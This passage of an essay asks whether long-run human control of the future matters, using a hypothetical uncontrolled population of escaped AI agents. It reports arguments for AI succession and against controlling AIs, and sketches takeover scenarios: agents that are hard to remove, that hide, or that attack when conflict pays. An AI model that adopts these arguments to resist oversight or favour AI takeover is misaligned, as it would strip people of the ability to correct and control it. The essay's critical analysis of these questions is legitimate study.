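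The population wouldn't need more influence than humans to do this kind of damage. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, worried that escaped agents would make it harder for governments and companies to slow AI development. If people are close to being able to choose their future, a fairly small population could interfere at a critical time. This claim is more modest than Segerie and Gédéon's, and it doesn't depend on humans having controlled the future before.

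If humans have never controlled the future, an AI population could still reduce their chance of gaining control, and the size of that loss would depend on how good the chance was. Suppose humans would otherwise have had a 20% chance of gaining control over the long-run future, and the AI population cut that to 5%, a loss of 15 percentage points. If their chance had been only 1%, they could lose one point at most. So to conclude that humans would lose nothing, someone would have to show that they were never going to control the future, which is much harder than showing that they haven't controlled it so far.

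Humans could also lose this prospect even if no AI escapes. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explores scenarios in which undirected evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being worth caring about. If something like that would have happened anyway, humans would lose less to an AI population.

It also matters who would otherwise control the future. Lee finds it absurd that billions of people could collectively control anything. Assadi counts humanity as having chosen its future if some group of humans chose the goals of the AIs that ran the world. That group might be a single government or company. Most people might then have no more say than they would under a population of uncontrolled agents, though the group in charge would at least be human.

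## What changes if control over the future is not a goal

In this section, control again means steering the long-run future. Whether it matters that humans are in charge depends on why people want control. Someone who mainly wants a happy world might prefer kind AIs to a cruel human government, while someone who thinks humans ought to run the world would still count the government's being human in its favour.

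A plan's non-goals are things it doesn't aim at, even though people might expect it to. A campaign against malaria may plan to hand out millions of bed nets, but if a vaccine ended the disease first, the campaign would have succeeded without them. Someone who calls long-run human control a non-goal sees it as something like the nets: it may be useful, perhaps even indispensable, but they would judge the future by something else.

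This differs from Hanson's claim that nobody ever had such control. A person can accept his history and still want humans to gain control, as Carlsmith does for the sake of argument, or reject his history and drop the goal. For example, the men who wrote the American constitution may have shaped the 21st century a great deal, but one could still think that what matters about that century is how well people live in it.

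People who welcome the idea of AI taking over from humans often treat the two claims as one. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who runs a podcast series about which AIs would deserve to succeed humanity, titled his episode with Richard Sutton *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs, then asked how much control one species should have over the future. The observation is fair, but it is as good a reason to give people more say as to give them less. People can reasonably want something they have never had, as with the billions who have never had safe drinking water.

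### When control is good in itself

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that the value of control depends on who controls whom or what, and that people who worry about AI tend to write as if more control were always better. People value control over a tool mostly for its results. They often value self-control for its own sake, as part of virtue or dignity. Controlling another adult is usually wrong in itself.

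Nyholm suggests that control over AI can sometimes be a kind of self-control. A hospital that uses an AI system to pursue its own aims is partly acting through that system, so losing control of the system means losing control of some of its own conduct. He compares this to getting drunk and then losing control of a car. But if an AI were a person, complete control over it would be more like slavery. It might then be dangerous to give up control and wrong to keep it. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, but he thinks that wanting total control over a robot that looks and acts like one is already in poor taste.

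On this account, a person who launches an agent and can no longer stop it has failed at self-control, even before the agent harms anyone. Steering the long-run future much less clearly counts as self-control, because the people who would live under a plan for the 24th century are other people. Deciding how they will live isn't slavery either, since they don't yet have wishes to override. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that would create one person. Diverting it to a button that would create someone else with different values may be wrong, but it wouldn't brainwash anyone.

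Nyholm also cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who includes control over one's environment in her list of ten capabilities that belong to a good life. Her examples include taking part in politics, working and owning property, which are powers that living people can have over their own surroundings. These powers are a good reason to value self-government for its own sake, but they don't entitle anyone to decide what happens in a thousand years, let alone in other galaxies.

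Even when control is only a means, too much of it can cause harm. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a motorway told it to stop, it would, and the cars behind might crash into it.

### The wish to control, and the bears

In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith argues that much of the wish to control the future comes from mistrust. A person who trusts neither nature nor intelligence to produce anything good will think the future is safe only if the right people steer it. Carlsmith sees this attitude most clearly in Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did a lot to make AI risk a public issue.

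This mistrust has no obvious stopping point. If slightly wrong values would ruin the future once a powerful enough agent pursued them, then most humans are dangerous too, because people disagree about values even after thinking hard. Taken to its extreme, the reasoning would lead each person to want sole control of the future. Carlsmith says the ideas tend toward this conclusion, but doesn't claim that Yudkowsky goes that far.

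Carlsmith would rather start from gentleness. He admires the film-maker Craig Foster, who dived every day for months to visit one octopus until she would ride on his hand. But he acknowledges that gentleness has limits, and tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

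Giving up long-run control as a goal wouldn't mean giving up on defence. People could keep uncontrolled agents away from hospitals and power stations without trying to decide what anyone will value in 500 years. Treadwell may well have been right that the bears deserved his care, but he still needed the fence, which wouldn't have determined how the bears lived. Carlsmith ends his series by defending some active steering as well.

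### What could take its place

One alternative is to aim for good lives for whoever exists, whether humans, animals or AIs. The best argument for this aim is that human control doesn't guarantee good lives. Humans control factory farms, where billions of animals live badly. A 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which lists aims that may matter as much as keeping AI under human control, mentions factory farming as a reason to doubt that a future run by humans would go well. It would be odd to call it a catastrophe if people and AIs flourished together for a million years with no human in charge.

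A world full of good lives might not include the people alive today. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would replace human beings with whatever produced more happiness from the same materials. Suppose the resources one person needs could support 100 digital minds, each just as happy. Total happiness would then be higher with the digital minds, even if people had to die to make room for them. Someone who judges the future by the total happiness in it can avoid this conclusion by adding rights that no amount of happiness outweighs, but people's protection would then come mostly from those rights.

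That is a reason to aim more directly at safety and self-government for people now living. Carlsmith separates two fears about AI that are usually grouped together. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments, which law and morality already forbid. The other is that AIs will gain so much power that their values, rather than human ones, shape the future.

Carlsmith isolates the fear about values by imagining a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and strictly law-abiding, and they spend their spare money on paperclips. They are cleverer and more productive than everyone else. Their work makes society richer, and within a few decades they are on course to have more power than all other groups combined. Everyone else keeps a secure home, ample by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

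Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from an invasion. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty land. People may compete with the sect, but he doesn't think they may attack it as they could attack someone trying to kill them. The main advantage of this approach is that people can agree on it while disagreeing about nearly everything else. *The technology of liberalism*, which builds on Carlsmith's series, expresses a similar hope for a world that is "good by many lights, rather than just one".

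The drawback is that people can lose nearly all their influence while everyone respects their boundaries. *Alignment and succession* points out that some versions of gradual disempowerment violate nobody's property rights. Suppose humans start out owning everything, and their wealth then grows tenfold while the world's total wealth grows 10,000-fold. They would end up owning 0.1% of the world's wealth, and would be unlikely to keep governing themselves if the owners of the other 99.9% tried to influence their elections. A standard that covers only people now living also leaves out everyone born later. And Carlsmith admits that a future could respect all these boundaries and still contain no love or joy, if nobody with power cared about either.

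People who are unsure what a good future looks like might prefer to protect the ability to notice and correct errors. Every past society has believed things that later ones found appalling, so ours probably does too, and a civilisation that can find and correct its mistakes doesn't need to get everything right first time. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives high priority to making humanity and its AIs wiser, meaning more careful about moral questions as well as better at forecasting. It suggests, among other things, training AIs to recognise questions on which there is very little evidence and leave those to people.

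This aim doesn't strictly require human control. AIs could also notice errors, perhaps better than humans, as long as somebody could act on what they found. The aim's weakness is that whether something is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. Hanson thinks voters made a mistake when they turned against nuclear power, but those voters believed they were avoiding one. A society with no agreed values could keep changing direction and call each change a correction. The aim works best for errors that people would recognise whatever their values, such as a policy that has the opposite of its intended effect.

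### Worthy successors

Some people would be content for humans to hand the future over entirely to the right kind of AI. Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so wise that people would "gladly prefer" it to set the future path of life, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. In The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees says the AI would have to be conscious. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly told guests at a 2015 birthday party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

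The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people hold such views but that they have great influence, Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to resist them. It also describes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling one of their invitation-only gatherings that AI could remain just a tool.

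Sutton gives the most developed case. In his interview with Patel he argued in four steps that succession to AIs, or to humans whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

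Patel accepted all four steps, but the last one seems doubtful, because the most intelligent people rarely run countries and many of them work for someone less intelligent. Even if succession were certain to happen eventually, that would be no reason to want it soon or to be careless about who the successors are. Death is also inevitable, but people still try to avoid dying early. Sutton accepts that some forms of succession would be better than others.

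Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession by AI are separate from the argument that it will happen. Humans create new intelligent beings by having children, without understanding how their minds work. Designed minds would be different because their makers could understand and improve them, and these minds could then design others. Sutton ranks this change with the formation of the stars and the beginning of life. He thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. If what people most admire in humanity is its curiosity, art and kindness, it seems narrow to insist that only beings with human DNA may carry these on.

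Patel mainly objected that kinship is not a good enough reason to hand over power. The Nazis were human, but anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing them power. Similarly, he argued, Russians in the 1900s had good reason to want change, but a sensible person would have asked what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, by teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning their careers.

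Sutton wondered whether there are any values on which everyone agrees, but he said that change should be voluntary. An uncontrolled AI population would not meet this condition, because nobody would have agreed to it. It would also be a poor candidate for Faggella's worthy successor. If selection shaped the agents, it would have favoured copies that were hard to remove, whether or not anyone would gladly prefer them. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, so people might step aside for successors that feel nothing, and there might then be nobody left to enjoy what those successors built.

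A more cautious version keeps AI successors in reserve, in case something like an incurable virus were about to end humanity. It is much easier to accept, because people would give up nothing they could have kept. But it does not support handing over control while humans are doing reasonably well.

### One case under five standards

Suppose that people cannot remove an AI population, and that over the centuries its behaviour determines the course of events more than human choices do. Suppose also that most people are unharmed. They have homes, friends and enough to eat, and many rarely think about the AIs.

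| What people aim at | Verdict on this case | Facts that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the long-run future | A loss by definition | None beyond the description |
| Good lives for whoever exists | Anything from very good to terrible | How well people live, and whether the agents have feelings and what those feelings are like |
| Safety and self-government for people now living | Tolerable if their own institutions still work | Who gets harmed, and whether votes, courts and property still count when the agents want something else |
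| The ability to notice and correct errors | Probably bad | Whether anyone, human or AI, can discover a serious mistake and reverse it |
| Worthy successors | Probably bad | What the agents value, whether they are conscious, and whether people would accept them if asked |

The word "most" is compatible with harm to many people. If the agents harmed only 1% of about eight billion people, they would harm 80 million. That would be a disaster by every standard in the table, though someone adding up good lives might think enough happiness elsewhere outweighed it.

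The case also assumes an AI population powerful enough to determine the long-run future. If the agents had no more influence than the Conficker computer worm, even someone whose only goal was long-run human control would have little to regret.

This population resembles Carlsmith's paperclip lovers, but he asks the reader to assume that they will keep respecting other people's boundaries even after they have most of the power. Nobody could guarantee that about agents outside human control. If the agents had a 1% chance of turning harmful each year, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century, and by then people would have no way to stop them. Even a peaceful lifetime would therefore be weak evidence that they would stay harmless.

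### What people would do differently

People who gave up the goal of long-run control would still have good reasons to prevent uncontrolled replication. The agents' values would come from whoever launched them, from accidents and perhaps from selection, and there is no reason to expect those values to be good. If they were bad, people would have trouble doing anything about it, which is a serious problem for anyone who cares about good lives, self-government, correcting errors or worthy successors. Patching devices and guarding model weights are also small burdens compared with the harm they might prevent.

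People's priorities would affect how drastic a remedy they would accept once a self-sustaining AI population existed. Someone who regards the loss of human control as the worst possible outcome could consider almost any remedy worthwhile, perhaps even the nuclear detonations that Vermeer considered. Someone who cares about how people live would compare the damage from the remedy with the damage from the agents. If the agents did little harm, that person would probably settle for suppressing them and monitoring them closely.

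A permanent human veto over AI decisions would also become harder to justify. If the goal is that humans control the future, they need the veto forever, however wise AIs become. By the other standards, the veto is a precaution whose value depends on how often AIs make harmful proposals. A veto might block 90% of harmful proposals and, by mistake, 10% of good ones. If 20% of 1,000 proposals are harmful, it stops 180 harmful ones and 80 good ones, which looks well worthwhile. If only 1% are harmful, it stops 9 harmful ones and 99 good ones, or 11 good proposals for each harmful one.

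The veto might still be worth keeping for decisions that nobody could undo, where one mistake can do far more harm than 11 missed opportunities. It probably wouldn't be worth keeping for ordering hospital supplies. People could therefore narrow the veto as AIs proved reliable, and keep it longest for irreversible choices.

Sutton dislikes the idea of controlling AIs. He asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He has also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* His question has some force if AIs can suffer or have interests of their own. But parents do restrain small children, and courts imprison adults who commit murder. A child also can't make a thousand copies of itself overnight,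 as an AI might. The comparison suggests that people should limit their power over AIs and have to justify using it, but not that they should have none.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith wants enough control over AIs' motivations and options for people to use the AIs' work safely. Someone could share that aim without wanting humans to decide everything that happens afterwards.

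The values people give to AIs would matter more. If control is the goal, an AI's values matter mainly because they affect whether it obeys, and nothing worth fighting for remains once control is lost. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that AIs might still do much better or worse after escaping human control. For example, they might be spiteful and want others to suffer, or they might be easy to satisfy and willing to leave others alone.

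This could change priorities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that humans lose control, and that on a scale of 0 to 100, the future is worth 70 if they keep control and 10 if they lose it. A project that cuts the chance of loss to 15% is worth 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. A project that improves the values of escaped AIs, so that the future without human control is worth 30 instead of 10, is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, though it would be worth nothing to someone who cared only about control.

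These numbers prove nothing about real projects. The essay's tentative guess is that futures in which humans lose control are less important to influence. According to the essay, almost succeeding at shaping an AI's values can also be worse than not trying. For example, an AI that understood human values perfectly could do great harm if someone accidentally told it to do what people disapprove of. So people should be more careful about how they shape AIs' values than the simple sum suggests.

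### Bargaining with AIs

People who didn't insist on controlling the future could offer AIs more in a bargain. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans should offer AIs some legal rights to make humans safer. They think humans and AIs with conflicting goals will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to a fight.

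Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, much as companies can. They don't think a right against needless harm, like the protection animals have, would do much to prevent conflict, because it wouldn't let AIs trade. With economic rights, AIs and humans could make many small deals that benefited both, and each side would lose the gains from future deals if it attacked.

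Suppose trade is worth one unit a year to an AI, with a 5% chance each year that the arrangement ends. The AI can then expect about 20 units from trading. If attacking has a 10% chance of winning 100 units, it is worth only 10, so the AI should keep trading. If the AI becomes strong enough to win 30% of the time, attacking is worth 30, which is more than it can expect from trade. Trade is therefore a better safeguard while AIs are fairly weak than it would be after they had become more powerful than humans. Carlsmith similarly says that tolerance has practical benefits mainly between parties of broadly similar power, and he expects that humans and AIs may be in that position at crucial stages.

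What AIs want also affects whether a bargain can work. Suppose an AI can accept a quarter of some resource or fight for all of it with a 40% chance of success. If it values every unit equally, it will fight, because 0.4 is more than 0.25. If its satisfaction instead grows with the square root of what it has, so that each extra unit matters less, a quarter is worth √0.25 = 0.5 to it. Fighting is still worth 0.4, so it will accept. The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls the AI that fights "fussier" and suggests studying whether developers can train AIs to be less fussy.

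Rights of this kind might persuade some uncontrolled agents to give up hiding, since they would then have legal income and property to lose. But each agent could promise only for itself, and courts couldn't enforce a contract against an agent they couldn't find. An agent that lived by fraud might also prefer to stay hidden. The offer could shrink an uncontrolled population, but people would still need to defend against the rest.

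Someone who wants humans to keep control could accept deals like these as a tactic but would object to giving AIs a lasting share of power. Someone with other goals might not object. Carlsmith thinks AIs might deserve such a share. He discusses Yudkowsky's proposal to have a very advanced AI do what all humans would want if they were wiser and better informed. If humans already shared the world with AIs whose interests mattered morally, he sees no good reason to leave out what those AIs would want. He argues that having different values from ours can't be enough to exclude them, because that standard would exclude many humans too.

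### Keeping the option

A powerful objection to dropping control as a goal is that humans can hand over control later, but may never get it back once they do. People who aren't sure what they want should therefore keep it until they are.

Waiting can be very valuable. Suppose handing over the future to AIs is equally likely to turn out wonderfully, worth 100, or terribly, worth 0, while keeping control forever is worth 70. Handing over now is worth 50 on average. If people wait until they know which way it would turn out, half of the time they hand over and get 100, and the other half they keep control and get 70, an average of 85.

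This assumes that the people in charge would hand over power if they found that they should, which rulers rarely do. If they did so only one time in five, waiting would be worth 73. That is only slightly better than keeping control forever, because in most cases they would keep control anyway.

Keeping humans in control can also be irreversible. Particular people would hold that control, not humanity as a whole, and the power needed to stop every uncontrolled agent on Earth would be very useful to anyone who also wanted to stop other humans. They could then lock in their own mistakes, including moral ones they hadn't noticed. In a podcast summary, Zershaaneh Qureshi reports one guest's worry that the personal beliefs of a handful of people are already shaping the most advanced AI. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton warns against centralised control based on fear and recommends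 decentralised cooperation.

In the example, suppose that waiting carries a risk of permanent rule by a small group, and that this outcome is worth 10. If the rulers can otherwise be trusted to hand over control when they should, waiting is better than handing over immediately unless the risk is above about 47%. If they would do so only one time in five, the threshold is about 37%. The reply is serious, but the risk must be very large to justify giving up control at once. The risk is a stronger reason to spread power among many people, with courts and elections that can remove those who misuse it.

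The value of keeping the option to hand over control also depends on the alternative. Handing over to AIs that people had studied for decades might at least have an even chance of going well. If an uncontrolled population took over, people would lose that option without having chosen who received control. That makes the case for keeping the option especially strong here, even for someone who hopes that AIs will one day run the world.

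The danger of concentrated power depends mostly on how people prevent such a population. Requiring television boxes to have a working login gives a government almost no power over its citizens, but inspecting every private computer for unauthorised AI gives it a great deal, which later governments might use for other purposes.
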